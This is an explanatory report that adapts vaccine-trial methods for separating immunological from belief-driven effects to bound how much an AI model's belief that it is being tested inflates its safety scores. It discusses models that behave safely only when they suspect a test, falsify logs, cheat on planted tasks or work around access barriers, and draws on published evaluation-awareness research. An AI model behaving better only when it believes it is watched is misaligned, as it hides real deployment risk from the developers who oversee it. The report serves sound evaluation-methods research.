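# Bounding how far an AI model's belief that it is being tested changes its safety scores

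## Why can a safety score mix what training did with what the model believes?

In a safety evaluation, testers give an AI model a set of tasks and count how often it does something it should not. The models here are large language models, which produce text and can also work as agents, carrying out a job over many steps with tools such as a file system. Developers give these models safety training, which is further training to make harmful behaviour rarer, and then check whether the count falls. People usually treat a lower count as evidence that the training worked, but it may also mean that the model has become better at noticing tests and behaves well when it notices one.

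Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because trial participants who guess which injection they got may change their behavior. Axelrod, Obolski and Nevo (2025), in *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials*, derived ranges for the vaccine's own effect that hold even when hidden factors affect both the guess and the risk of infection. Nobody appears to have published such ranges for an AI model.

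### One test, two checkpoints

In a test of the kind OpenAI describes in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an agent keeps a log of measurements. Some values exceed a required threshold, and recording them honestly will bring a penalty. The testers check whether the agent falsifies the log. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

The developer saves one copy of the model, called a checkpoint, before safety training and another after it. Each checkpoint attempts the task 1,000 times, and each complete attempt is a run. The earlier checkpoint falsifies the log in 400 runs and the later one in 200, so the unsafe rate (the share of runs in which the model does what the test counts as unsafe) falls from 40% to 20%. The testers also read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and find that the earlier checkpoint believed it was being tested in 200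 runs and the later one in 600.

In this report, a model's "belief" means whether it treats a given run as a test. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious.

Several different histories could produce these scores. Training may have made the model more honest, while its belief about being tested has no effect. Each checkpoint then falsifies the log at a fixed rate, 40% for the earlier one and 20% for the later one, whether or not it suspects a test. Or training may have left the model's honesty unchanged. Suppose both checkpoints falsify the log in half of the runs in which they suspect nothing, and never when they suspect a test. The earlier checkpoint suspects nothing in 800 runs, so it falsifies 400 logs. The later one suspects nothing in 400 runs, so it falsifies 200. The unsafe rate halves only because the later checkpoint suspects a test more often.

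A mixture of safer behavior and more suspicion can also produce totals of 400 and 200. Suppose the earlier checkpoint falsifies in 45% of unsuspecting runs and 20% of suspecting ones, and the later checkpoint in 35% and 10%. Training then lowered the unsafe rate by ten percentage points whether or not the model suspected a test, and the rise in suspicion caused the other ten points of the fall.

Two terms distinguish these routes. The direct effect of training is how much safety training changes the unsafe rate when the model's belief about the test is the same before and after. The effect of belief is how much the unsafe rate of one checkpoint changes when only its belief about the test changes. The direct effect accounts for all of the fall in the first history, none of it in the second, and half of it in the mixture.

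The difference matters once the model is deployed to real users. If the model does not suspect a test there, the share of logs it falsifies would drop from 40% to 20% under the first history and from 45% to 35% under the mixture. Under the second history it would not drop, since both checkpoints would falsify half of their logs. OpenAI argues more generally that good behaviour that depends on a belief in monitoring appears only in the part of deployment where the model holds that belief, and that a model that wrongly concludes nobody is watching may misbehave in front of real users. Some of the improvement could still carry over if the model mistakes real users for testers, but this is unreliable because the developer does not control how often that happens.

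Suspicion of being tested can also make a model's safety score worse. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognizes a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the testers reward obedience. More suspicion raises such a model's unsafe rate, and comparing its scores before and after training would hide part of what the training achieved.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, use "eval-production behavior gap" to mean the difference between a model's performance on an evaluation and its performance on comparable decisions with real users. A gap at a single checkpoint makes the score a bad guide to the level of risk, but if the gap stayed the same size throughout training, the testers would still get the change right in percentage points. In the second history above, the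 earlier checkpoint scores 40% in the test and 50% in unsuspecting use, while the later one scores 20% and 50%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 30. The testers would mistake that growth for a benefit of training.

### Models that notice tests

Evaluation awareness usually means a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than deployed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that noticing a test, saying so and acting on it are separate, and a model may notice a test without doing the other two. The awareness is "verbalised" when the model's written reasoning mentions the test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) study recognition that leaves no trace in the text in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. The count of 200 and 600 suspecting runs above assumes there are no such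 cases.

There is now little doubt that evaluation awareness occurs in language models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites research and developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 that describe it in both proprietary models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The paper's comparison of checkpoints indicates that training can strengthen it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being in an evaluation too often for the results to be reliable. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that a current Anthropic model cheats less when the prompt says that its behaviour is being tested, though peralice calls the post very tentative.

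All this bears on whether a model's behaviour under test conditions is a reliable proxy for its behaviour in deployment. Most users of safety scores assume that it is without saying so, an assumption that Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) call silent in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*.

### Why sorting the runs by belief is not enough

The testers in the example recorded the model's belief in every run, so they could take only the runs in which it did not suspect a test and compare those from before training with those from after. This comparison would immediately distinguish the three histories. But nobody assigned the beliefs, and a randomised trial shows why that matters.

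In a randomised vaccine trial, researchers assign each participant by chance to get either the vaccine or a placebo, an injection without the active ingredient. Because the assignment doesn't depend on age, health or temperament, the two groups in a large trial resemble each other on average, even in traits that nobody measured. Any sizeable difference in infections must therefore come from something that happened after the assignment. The researchers also blind the participants, meaning they don't tell them which injection they received, so the two groups have no reason to behave differently. Participants may still guess which one they got, for instance if the vaccine causes more sore arms than the placebo does.

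The two checkpoints face the same tasks, so the fall from 40% to 20% is an effect of the training, chance aside. But it is the total effect, which includes any change that came from training altering the model's belief that it is being tested. The test has no equivalent of blinding to keep that belief the same across checkpoints.

Statisticians describe this difficulty using potential outcomes, which are what the same unit would do under each of several conditions. Here the unit is a run. For a run in which the later checkpoint suspected a test and kept an honest log, the theory supposes there is also a fact about what the checkpoint would have done without the suspicion. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and repeating the prompt doesn't reveal the missing one, because it starts a new run in which the checkpoint forms its belief anew. In a vaccine trial, random assignment solves this problem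 for averages, because the placebo group shows roughly what would have happened to the vaccinated group without the vaccine, but suspicion was not randomly assigned to runs.

Suspecting and unsuspecting runs may therefore differ in other ways. Suppose, as one possibility, that the earlier checkpoint reasons at length in some runs and briefly in others. Long reasoning makes it more likely to notice the test. Long reasoning also makes it more likely to see that falsifying a log is wrong. The 1,000 runs of the earlier checkpoint in the mixed history could then break down like this:

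| Runs of the earlier checkpoint | Falsified when suspecting a test | Falsified when not suspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (250 runs) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Short reasoning (750 runs) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 350 of 700 (50%) |
| All 1,000 runs | 40 of 200 (20%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |

Suspicion doesn't change the rate of falsification among either long runs or short runs. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that suspicion more than halves the rate, because the length of the reasoning influences both the belief and the behaviour. This is confounding. When nobody has measured a factor that influences both, it is called a hidden common cause, or unmeasured confounder, and is usually written U. A careful tester could easily measure the length of reasoning and sort runs by it, but the worry is about factors that nobody has thought of or knows how to record.

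Comparisons between checkpoints can also mislead. After training, the model doesn't suspect a test in only 400 runs, down from 800. If the new suspicion arose mostly in runs with long reasoning, the remaining 400 are mostly short runs, where falsification is common, and comparing them with the earlier 800 would understate the training's effect. A different hidden cause could just as easily make the comparison overstate it.

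A causal diagram keeps track of such claims, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to what it affects. In this example, the arrow from training straight to behaviour is the direct effect. A second route runs from training to belief and then to behaviour. The hidden common cause U has arrows to both belief and behaviour. An arrow means only that an influence is possible, and its size may be zero. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out any influence, so an analyst who omits U has assumed that the problem in the table does not exist.

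### A single answer or a range

Statisticians call an effect point identified when the data and assumptions together determine a single value for it. Under partial identification, they determine only a range that must contain the effect, and the ends of that range are called bounds. Missing records are the simplest example of partial identification.

Suppose that a disk fault destroys the records of 30 runs out of 100. In the 70 that survive, the agent falsified the log 21 times. The unsafe rate for all 100 runs therefore lies between 21%, if the agent was honest in every lost run, and 51%, if it falsified the log in all of them. The range is 30 points wide because 30 of the 100 outcomes are missing, and no analysis of the surviving records can narrow it. To get a single number, the testers have to make an assumption about the lost runs. The most natural assumption is that they resembled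 the surviving ones, which gives 30%. That seems fair for a disk fault, but it would be a bad assumption if the records had vanished because the agent tampered with the machine.

This range differs from a margin of error, which reflects chance variation in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows. If 30% of the records were missing, the range would be 30 points wide even with a million runs.

Assumptions can gradually narrow the interval. If the testers assume only that the lost runs were at least as bad as the surviving ones, the lower end rises from 21% to 30% and the upper end stays at 51%. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between how informative a conclusion is and how credible it is. Stronger assumptions shrink the interval, sometimes to a single point, but they also increase the risk of a precise but wrong answer.

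The change in unsafe rate between two checkpoints is less certain than either rate alone, because the widths of the two ranges add up. Suppose these 100 runs belong to the later checkpoint, and the earlier one also lost 30 records and falsified the log in 42 of its surviving 70 runs. The earlier checkpoint's unsafe rate is then between 42% and 72%. The change due to training could be anything from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 9, so the testers cannot tell whether training helped. A large enough effect would still be detectable despite the wide ranges. If the earlier checkpoint had falsified the log in 63 of the 70 runs, its rate would be at least 63%, against at most 51% for the later one, so the rate would have fallen by at least 12 points whatever the lost records contained.

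A model's belief that it is being tested creates missing outcomes in much the same way, even when every record survives. A run in which the checkpoint suspected a test doesn't show what it would have done if it hadn't, and that unsuspecting behaviour matters most for deployment. In the log test, this outcome is missing in 200 of 1,000 runs for the earlier checkpoint and in 600 for the later one. The training that lowered the score therefore also left the testers with fewer runs that show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

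## How do vaccine researchers separate the vaccine's own effect from changed behaviour?

A vaccine trial also leaves some outcomes unobserved, such as how many participants who guessed they got the vaccine would have caught the disease if they had guessed placebo. But if investigators ask each participant for a guess, and a few conditions hold, they can work out the missing infection rates from an ordinary trial.

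### How blinding breaks

A good placebo has no effect on the disease and feels just like the vaccine. Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023) point out in *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* that the salt water injected in many trials often doesn't feel like the vaccine. One of their examples is a Hong Kong trial from the 2009–10 flu season, reported in *Protective efficacy against pandemic influenza of seasonal influenza vaccination in children*, in which Cowling, Ng and colleagues randomly assigned 796 children to a seasonal flu vaccine or a salt-water injection. Half of the vaccinated children had pain or soreness at the injection site, compared with 21% of the others. Such a difference can break the blinding, and Axelrod and colleagues suspect that this happened in ENSEMBLE2, a COVID-19 vaccine trial.

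Such beliefs distort a trial if they change how people behave. People who feel protected may meet more friends or stop wearing a mask, which epidemiologists call risk compensation. The evidence for it is mixed. Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2026), in *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour*, cite French surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic in which, in some months, vaccinated people were less likely to avoid gatherings and wear masks. They also cite studies that found no change in behaviour after vaccination, and reports from some countries that unvaccinated people followed public health rules least.

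Investigators can check the blinding by asking participants which injection they think they got. Stensrud and colleagues could not find a vaccine trial that had done so, and in 2024 they published a letter, *A call for blinding assessments in dengue vaccine trials*. CONSORT, a standard guideline for reporting trials, once required a report on whether blinding had worked but dropped the requirement because the answers are hard to interpret. For example, someone who stays healthy through an outbreak may conclude that they got the vaccine, in which case the outcome caused the guess. The methods below require participants to guess after any side effects but before the infections.

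### Separating the injection from the message

Stensrud and colleagues treat the injection and what the participant hears about it as two different interventions. They use five main variables:

- A is the injection: 1 for the vaccine, 0 for the placebo.
- M is the message: 1 if the participant hears "you are vaccinated", 0 for "you are unvaccinated", and -1 if the investigators keep the participant blinded.
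- B is the belief: 1 if the participant believes the injection was the vaccine, 0 if not.
- S is a side effect, such as a sore arm: 1 if it occurs, 0 if not.
- Y is the outcome: 1 if the participant becomes infected during the trial, 0 if not.

Y(a,m) is a participant's potential outcome under injection a and message m. Its average, E[Y(a,m)], is the share of people who would become infected if everyone received that injection and message.

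In an ordinary two-arm trial, researchers assign A at random and M is -1 for everybody, so the trial compares E[Y(1,-1)] with E[Y(0,-1)]. Outside the trial, people know whether they have had the vaccine, so M equals A. The two-arm trial has no participants for whom M equals A.

A four-arm trial would also randomise the message. Researchers would tell half of the vaccine group and half of the placebo group that they are vaccinated, and tell the other participants that they are not. This would give all four averages in which M is 0 or 1.

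The six-arm trial is a thought experiment that combines these four arms with the two blinded ones. Stensrud and colleagues use it to state when people who guessed which injection they received are comparable with people who learned it from an investigator.

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is the share of infections that a vaccine prevents. The framework splits it into several quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | Plain reading |
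|---|---|---|
| VE(m) | 1 − E[Y(1,m)] / E[Y(0,m)] | Share of infections the vaccine prevents when everyone gets message m |
| VE_M(a) | 1 − E[Y(a,1)] / E[Y(a,0)] | Share of infections prevented by hearing "vaccinated" instead of "unvaccinated", with injection a for everyone; negative if the message raises the risk |
| VE_T | 1 − E[Y(1,1)] / E[Y(0,0)] | Share of infections prevented when people get the vaccine and know it, compared with going without and knowing that |

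A blinded trial normally reports VE(-1). VE(0) and VE(1) hold the message fixed, so they measure the vaccine's effect on the immune system, as long as the injection doesn't otherwise change people's exposure to the disease. A vaccine that gave children a fever and kept them home from school during an outbreak would break that condition. VE(0) and VE(1) may differ from each other, because a vaccine may protect cautious people better than careless ones, or the reverse.

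VE_T combines the effects of the injection and the message, and the parts multiply:

1 − VE_T = [1 − VE_M(0)] × [1 − VE(1)]

From left to right, this starts with unvaccinated people who know their status, then changes what they are told, and then changes the injection. Changing the injection first gives the same total, using VE(0) and VE_M(1).

A simple case, adapted from Stensrud and colleagues, shows how broken blinding distorts VE(-1). Suppose that people who believe they are vaccinated run twice the risk of infection, and that the vaccine cuts the risk by 65% whatever they believe. VE(0) and VE(1) are then both 65%, and VE_T is only 30%, because vaccinated people who know their status have 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 times the risk of unvaccinated people who know theirs. If half of each arm believes it got the vaccine, the doubling affects both arms equally and the trial reports 65%. If half of the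 placebo arm but all of the vaccine arm believes it, the trial reports 1 − 0.7/1.5, or 53%. (The paper's prose has VE(-1) rising above VE(0) and VE(1) when blinding breaks in this way, but its formula has it falling below them.)

A perfectly blinded trial would therefore correctly measure the vaccine's effect through the immune system as 65%, but it would still poorly predict what happens when people know whether they were vaccinated.

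### Why nobody runs the four-arm trial

Researchers have run trials of this kind, called "balanced placebo designs", with everyday drugs. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) lists alcohol, caffeine and nicotine among the substances tested on healthy volunteers. In the caffeine trial of *Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, researchers gave some volunteers caffeine twice, telling them once that it was caffeine and once that it was a placebo. They gave other volunteers a placebo under the same two descriptions. The review *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects* finds that just believing one has taken caffeine can improve mood and alertness, and that the effect of expectation is sometimes as large as the drug's.

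The design requires the researchers to lie to half of the participants. Miller and colleagues argue that this is worse than ordinary placebo use, because participants in a blinded trial know that they may get either treatment, and the researchers withhold information without saying anything false. With a vaccine, the lie could also cause physical harm, since an unvaccinated person who feels protected may take risks and catch the disease. Stensrud and colleagues know of no vaccine trial that has used the design.

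Miller and colleagues suggest warning volunteers that the researchers will mislead some of them, so that volunteers can consent to being misled. This would make the trial more honest, but volunteers who expect lies might not believe what the researchers tell them, and the design depends on their believing it.

Another compromise is to leave out the most troubling arm. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* had no group that drank alcohol and was told it was alcohol-free. The other three groups are enough to estimate VE(1), VE_M(0) and VE_T, but not VE(0) or VE_M(1). A vaccine trial with this design would still have to tell some unprotected people that they were protected, which is more dangerous than telling protected people that they were not.

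### Recovering the four arms from two

A blinded trial that doesn't record which treatment participants think they got provides almost no information about the effect in people who know. Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz (2026) show this in *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials*, using a trial of two treatments against tooth decay in New York schools. Decay stopped in 56% of the children who got the newer treatment and 46% of the others, so the effect under blinding was about 10 percentage points. Without further assumptions, the effect among children who knew their treatment could be anything from −100 to +100 points, because the trial included no such children. Assuming that blinding makes no difference on average brings the estimate back to 10 points, but this presupposes an answer to the question being studied.

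Stensrud and colleagues learn more from the two-arm trial by recording B. They show that three conditions are then enough to determine a single value for each E[Y(a,m)] when m is 0 or 1.

Everyone in the four-arm trial must believe the message they hear, whether it is "vaccinated" or "unvaccinated". In symbols, B = M with probability 1, where B is the belief and M is the message.

Each arm of the real trial must include some people who believe they got the vaccine and some who believe they got the placebo, so that Pr(B = b | A = a) > 0 for every a and b, where the vertical bar means "given". If the vaccine made everyone who got it so ill that none of them believed they had the placebo, the trial would have no data on how often vaccinated people with that belief become infected.

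A belief must also have the same effect on infection whether it came from a message or from the participant's own guess. In the six-arm trial, participants with the same injection (A) and the same belief (B) must have the same rate of infection (Y), whatever message (M) they got. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ M | A, B, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

The result then follows in four steps:

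1. In the four-arm trial, chance assigns both the injection and the message, so E[Y(a,m)] = Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, M = m).
2. Everyone there believes the message, so adding the belief changes nothing: this equals Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, M = m, B = m).
3. People who heard the message have the same infection rate as blinded people with the same injection who guessed it, so this equals Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, M = -1, B = m).
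4. Everyone in the two-arm trial has M = -1, so this is simply the infection rate there among people with injection a and belief m.

In short:

E[Y(a,m)] = Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, B = m)

The proof also assumes that all these trials draw on the same population, and that one participant's vaccination doesn't protect another.

To estimate VE(0), an analyst therefore compares vaccinated and unvaccinated participants who all believed they had the placebo. To estimate VE_T, the analyst compares vaccinated participants who guessed "vaccine" with placebo recipients who guessed "placebo". Sorting participants by belief in this way is generally unsafe, and it is valid here only because of the third condition.

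That condition fails if the message affects infection other than through belief, though Stensrud and colleagues think such an effect would be contrived in most trials. The more serious threat is a hidden common cause of belief and infection. In an example from Axelrod and colleagues, optimists are more inclined to believe they received the vaccine, and may also be more outgoing and so meet more infectious people. The people in the two-arm trial who believe they were vaccinated are then disproportionately outgoing, and their infection rate overstates the rate that would result if investigators told everyone they were vaccinated. Investigators cannot detect this from the trial, because no participant heard a message.

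Grouping patients by which treatment they believe they received can produce an error large enough to reverse a trial's conclusion. In June 2024, a consultant to Lykos, which was seeking approval for MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, showed advisers to the US drug regulator how the treatment effect varied with what patients believed they had taken. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues simulated a trial in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* (2026) to show why such comparisons can mislead. The simulated treatment helped patients, but it appeared to harm them when the researchers grouped them by belief.

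If the investigators have measured the common cause, they can correct for it. Call it L, for instance a score for optimism recorded before the injection. They find the infection rate for each injection and belief at every level of L, then average those rates according to how common each level is among all participants:

E[Y(a,m)] = Σ_l Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, B = m, L = l) × Pr(L = l)

Axelrod and colleagues consider the absence of hidden common causes the strongest of the conditions, and their ranges do without it.

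### When frailty causes side effects

Side effects can also give belief and infection a common cause. Suppose that frail people get sore arms more often and also catch infections more easily. A sore arm makes people think that they got the vaccine, so frail people are overrepresented among those who believe they were vaccinated. Investigators can deal with this by recording the side effect, S, without measuring frailty, provided that frailty influences belief only through S.

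The third condition then becomes weaker. The source of a belief must make no difference among people with the same injection, the same belief and the same side effects, and the message must not affect the side effects. In symbols, Y ⊥ M | A, S, B and S ⊥ M | A. Each arm must also contain people with and without side effects, and each of those groups must contain people with both beliefs. Stensrud and colleagues prove that, together with B = M, these conditions give

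E[Y(a,m)] = Σ_s Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, S = s, B = m) × Pr(S = s | A = a)

A hypothetical vaccine arm of 1,000 people shows what the formula does:

| Group | Believe "vaccine" | Infected | Believe "placebo" | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore arm (500) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| No soreness (500) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |

Of the 500 people who believe they got the vaccine, 90 (18%) become infected. But four fifths of them have sore arms, compared with half of the whole trial group. If everyone in the group held that belief, the infection rate would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. The same correction raises the rate for the belief "placebo" from 6% to 7.5%. Believing "vaccine" therefore doubles the risk, although the unadjusted rates differ by a factor of three.

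The correction is incomplete if frailty also affects people's beliefs by making them more anxious, and anxiety changes their guesses whether or not they have a sore arm.

### Four efficacies for one flu vaccine

Stensrud and colleagues built a simulation around the Hong Kong trial, using its result for the pandemic H1N1 strain. About 17% of the placebo group and 9% of the vaccine group became infected, which gives VE(-1) = 1 − 0.09/0.17 = 47%. The share of children with sore arms also comes from the trial. For the beliefs they had to choose values, and assumed that 70% of children with a sore arm and 18% of the others would think that they had the vaccine. They also set the efficacies under each message, choosing values that reproduce the trial's infection rates:

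| Message | Infected after placebo | Infected after vaccine | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (M = -1) | 17.0% | 9.0% | VE(-1) = 47% |
| "Unvaccinated" (M = 0) | 14.0% | 8.4% | VE(0) = 40% |
| "Vaccinated" (M = 1) | 24.4% | 9.8% | VE(1) = 60% |

The headings of the two infection columns in the preprint's table are swapped. As printed, the table shows that 17% of vaccinated children and 9% of the placebo group became infected, which would mean the vaccine nearly doubled the risk.

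VE_T is 30%, from comparing vaccinated children who know they are vaccinated (9.8% risk) with unvaccinated children who know they are not (14.0%). It is lower than all the other efficacies because believing they are vaccinated raises children's risk in this simulation. Among placebo recipients, this belief raises the risk by 75%, from 14.0% to 24.4%, so VE_M(0) is −75%. Among vaccinated children, it raises the risk by only about 17%. Multiplying the 1.75 risk ratio for belief among placebo recipients by 0.40, the ratio of 9.8% to 24.4%, gives 0.70, which matches a VE_T of 30%.

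The blinded row is a mixture of the other two. Given the assumed beliefs and the trial's figures for soreness, 44% of the vaccine arm and 29% of the placebo arm think they got the vaccine. The placebo rate is then 0.29 × 24.4% + 0.71 × 14.0%, or about 17%. If the vaccine arm had been no more likely to guess "vaccine" than the placebo arm, the trial's result would have been about 48% instead of 47%, so broken blinding has little effect in this example. Most of the gap between 47% and 30% arises because people in the trial are unsure whether they got the vaccine, while people outside it know.

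Stensrud and colleagues tested the formula that adjusts for side effects on 1,000 simulated trials of the original size. The average estimates were 38% for VE(0), 57.5% for VE(1) and 27% for VE_T, all slightly below the true values. In trials ten times larger, they were within a percentage point of the true values. Comparing infection rates only among children with sore arms gave an efficacy of 55.5% in the larger trials, and comparing them only among children without sore arms gave 45.6%. Neither matches any of the four efficacies. The data were simulated to satisfy the formula's conditions, so the results show that the formula works when those conditions hold, but not whether they hold for real children.

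The 30%, 40% and 60% figures are also not findings about the actual vaccine, since they depend on beliefs and behaviour that nobody measured. It would be hard to tell them apart in a trial of this size anyway. Cowling and colleagues report an efficacy of 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 67%, and all four efficacies lie inside that interval.

### Natural direct effects

VE(0) and VE(1) describe worlds in which everyone holds the same belief. Gonçalves and colleagues propose a different target, the natural direct effect, which lets people differ as they normally would. They measure behaviour itself, such as the number of social contacts, and compare two infection rates. One is the rate among unvaccinated people. The other is the rate the same people would have if they got the vaccine but went on behaving as they would have without it. In symbols, with C(0) for a person's behaviour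 without the vaccine, the effect is

E[Y(1,C(0))] − E[Y(0,C(0))]

In one numerical example, 30% of people behave riskily without the vaccine and 70% do with it. Risky behaviour carries an infection risk of 35% without the vaccine and 21% with it, and safe behaviour carries a risk of 25% without it and 14% with it. When behaviour is free to change, 28% of unvaccinated people and 18.9% of vaccinated people become infected, so efficacy is 32.5%. If vaccinated people behaved as they would have without the vaccine, 16.1% of them would become infected and efficacy would be 42.5%. Efficacy would be 40% if everyone were made to behave riskily and 44% if everyone were made to behave safely.

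Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the natural direct effect is often closer to what a health authority could achieve. A campaign can encourage people to keep up their usual precautions after vaccination, but it can hardly make everyone behave the same way.

The method requires an additional assumption that no experiment can check. After adjusting for the measured factors, people's outcomes if they were vaccinated and behaved in a given way must be independent of how they would have behaved unvaccinated. Testing this would require observing the same person both with and without the vaccine. The method also requires that no hidden factor influences both behaviour and infection, so a trait like optimism is as much of a problem here as it is for Stensrud and colleagues. For trials of psychedelic drugs, Loewinger and colleagues consider the natural direct effect less relevant and unlikely to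 be identifiable, and they prefer to hold patients' expectations at a fixed level.

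## What does each part of a vaccine trial correspond to in a test of an AI model?

The vaccine framework carries over to a safety test with the same mathematics, but some of its parts change meaning.

| Symbol | Vaccine trial | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Vaccine (1) or placebo (0) | Checkpoint from after safety training (1) or before it (0) |
| M | "You are vaccinated" (1), "you are unvaccinated" (0) or nothing (-1) | The prompt states that the run is a test (1), that it is deployment (0) or neither (-1) |
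| B | The participant believes the injection was the vaccine | The model treats the run as a test |
| S | A side effect, such as a sore arm | A visible by-product of training that prompts suspicion, such as a habit of remarking that a scenario looks contrived |
| Y | Infection | An unsafe act |
| U | A hidden trait, such as optimism | A hidden feature of the run that affects both suspicion and behaviour |

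An ordinary safety test corresponds to the two-arm trial. The testers give neither checkpoint a message, so in the log test they compare E[Y(1,-1)], which is 20%, with E[Y(0,-1)], which is 40%.

Running both checkpoints on the same prompts corresponds to randomisation in a vaccine trial. Randomisation makes the trial's two arms alike on average, but testers can give both checkpoints identical tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, describes a large comparison of this kind. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce that turn. Any difference in the results beyond chance therefore comes from the models.

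The tasks must also resemble real use, just as trial participants must resemble the people who will get the vaccine. In OpenAI's comparison, another model simulated the replies from software tools. When a judge model saw a simulated run beside the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

A vaccine is a fixed substance, but A covers everything that happened to the model between the two checkpoints. If the developer also trained the model to write better code in that period, the comparison includes the effects of that coding training. Testers need checkpoints from immediately before and after safety training to isolate its effect. Astra and Sol are separate releases that differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of that effect.

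The side effect, S, is also a less exact match. A sore arm is different from a guess about which injection was given, but a model's remark that a scenario looks contrived is nearly the same as the belief that it is being tested. The formula that adjusts for side effects needs runs with all four combinations of remark and belief. If a model never makes the remark without also holding the belief, one combination has no runs and the formula fails.

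Even the simpler formula needs some runs of each checkpoint in which the model does not suspect a test. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked on being tested in all three scenarios, and Anthropic expected that it was also highly aware of being tested in runs where it made no remark (quoted in Willison, 2025). If so, few or none of the runs had B = 0.

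### A belief about the setting

A trial participant's belief is about which treatment they received, so the correct belief differs between the arms. A model's belief is about whether it is being tested. During the test both checkpoints are being tested, and in deployment neither is, so the correct belief is always the same for both.

This changes what good blinding means. Vaccine researchers want participants to be unsure whether they received the vaccine, while testers usually want the model to mistake the test for real work.

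Stensrud and colleagues call blinding successful if the injection has no effect on participants' belief about which injection they received. Investigators can check this by comparing the share of participants in each arm who guess "vaccine". Testers can likewise compare how often each of the two checkpoints suspects a test. In the log test, the earlier checkpoint does so in 20% of runs and the later one in 60%, so the blinding has failed.

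But passing this check is less informative in a model test than in a vaccine trial. Two checkpoints that both suspect a test in every run would pass, yet the testers would learn nothing about how either behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### The quantities that matter for deployment

VE_T is often the vaccine effect that matters most to a health authority, because people vaccinated outside a trial know they got the vaccine.

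Safety training and the belief in a test do not arrive together in this way. Real users are not testing either checkpoint, so the useful comparison keeps the message at 0 for both:

R(0) = 1 − E[Y(1,0)] / E[Y(0,0)]

R(0) is the share of unsafe acts that training prevents when both checkpoints believe they are in deployment. The second target, E[Y(1,0)], is the trained model's rate of unsafe acts under the same belief.

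Nobody tells a deployed model that it is deployed. M = 0 stands for any run in which the model takes the work to be real, which seems to be usual in deployment. In the real staff conversations OpenAI used for its comparison, it found reasoning about a possible test in only 0.76% of runs. If models in real use also rarely suspect a test without mentioning it in their reasoning, the unsafe rate there will be very close to E[Y(1,0)].

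The three histories of the log test show how far these quantities can diverge. The figures assume that no hidden factor influences both suspicion and behaviour:

| What training did | Reduction in the test, R(-1) | R(0) | E[Y(1,0)] | Counterpart of VE_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model more honest | 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Only made it more suspicious | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Did some of both | 50% | 22% | 35% | 78% |

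The last column compares a trained model that believes it is being tested with an untrained model that believes it is deployed. No user or developer has to choose between those two. The column's figure is also the most misleading in the table, because it reaches 100% when training has not made the model any more honest.

Developers need both targets because a relative reduction doesn't show how much unsafe behaviour remains. OpenAI gave both models workplace tasks that included a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, a reduction of 70%. In the coding comparison, a monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%. The reduction is larger in the workplace tasks, but Astra's remaining rate is about 300 times as high there as in the coding comparison. A developer would look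 at R(0) to judge whether a training method works, but would care more about E[Y(1,0)] when deciding whether to release the model.

E[Y(1,0)] is also easier to pin down. It depends only on the later checkpoint, while R(0) inherits the uncertainty about both.

A small experiment by peralice suggests that the reduction can depend heavily on the message. The task included a planted opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it.

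Treating the two releases as the two checkpoints gives R(-1) = 1 − 34/57, or 40%, and R(1) = 1 − 7/53, or 87%. Neither figure is R(0), because measuring R(0) would require a prompt that convinced both models they were doing real work. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line, and cheated less in those runs, R(0) would probably be below 40%. Both figures come from a single task, and the added line is unusually blunt.

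### Which way the belief moves the score

In the vaccine examples, people who believe they are vaccinated take more risks and catch more infections, so broken blinding makes the vaccine look worse than it is. The bias runs in the opposite direction for safety training, which looks better than it is because a model that believes it is being tested is expected to commit fewer unsafe acts.

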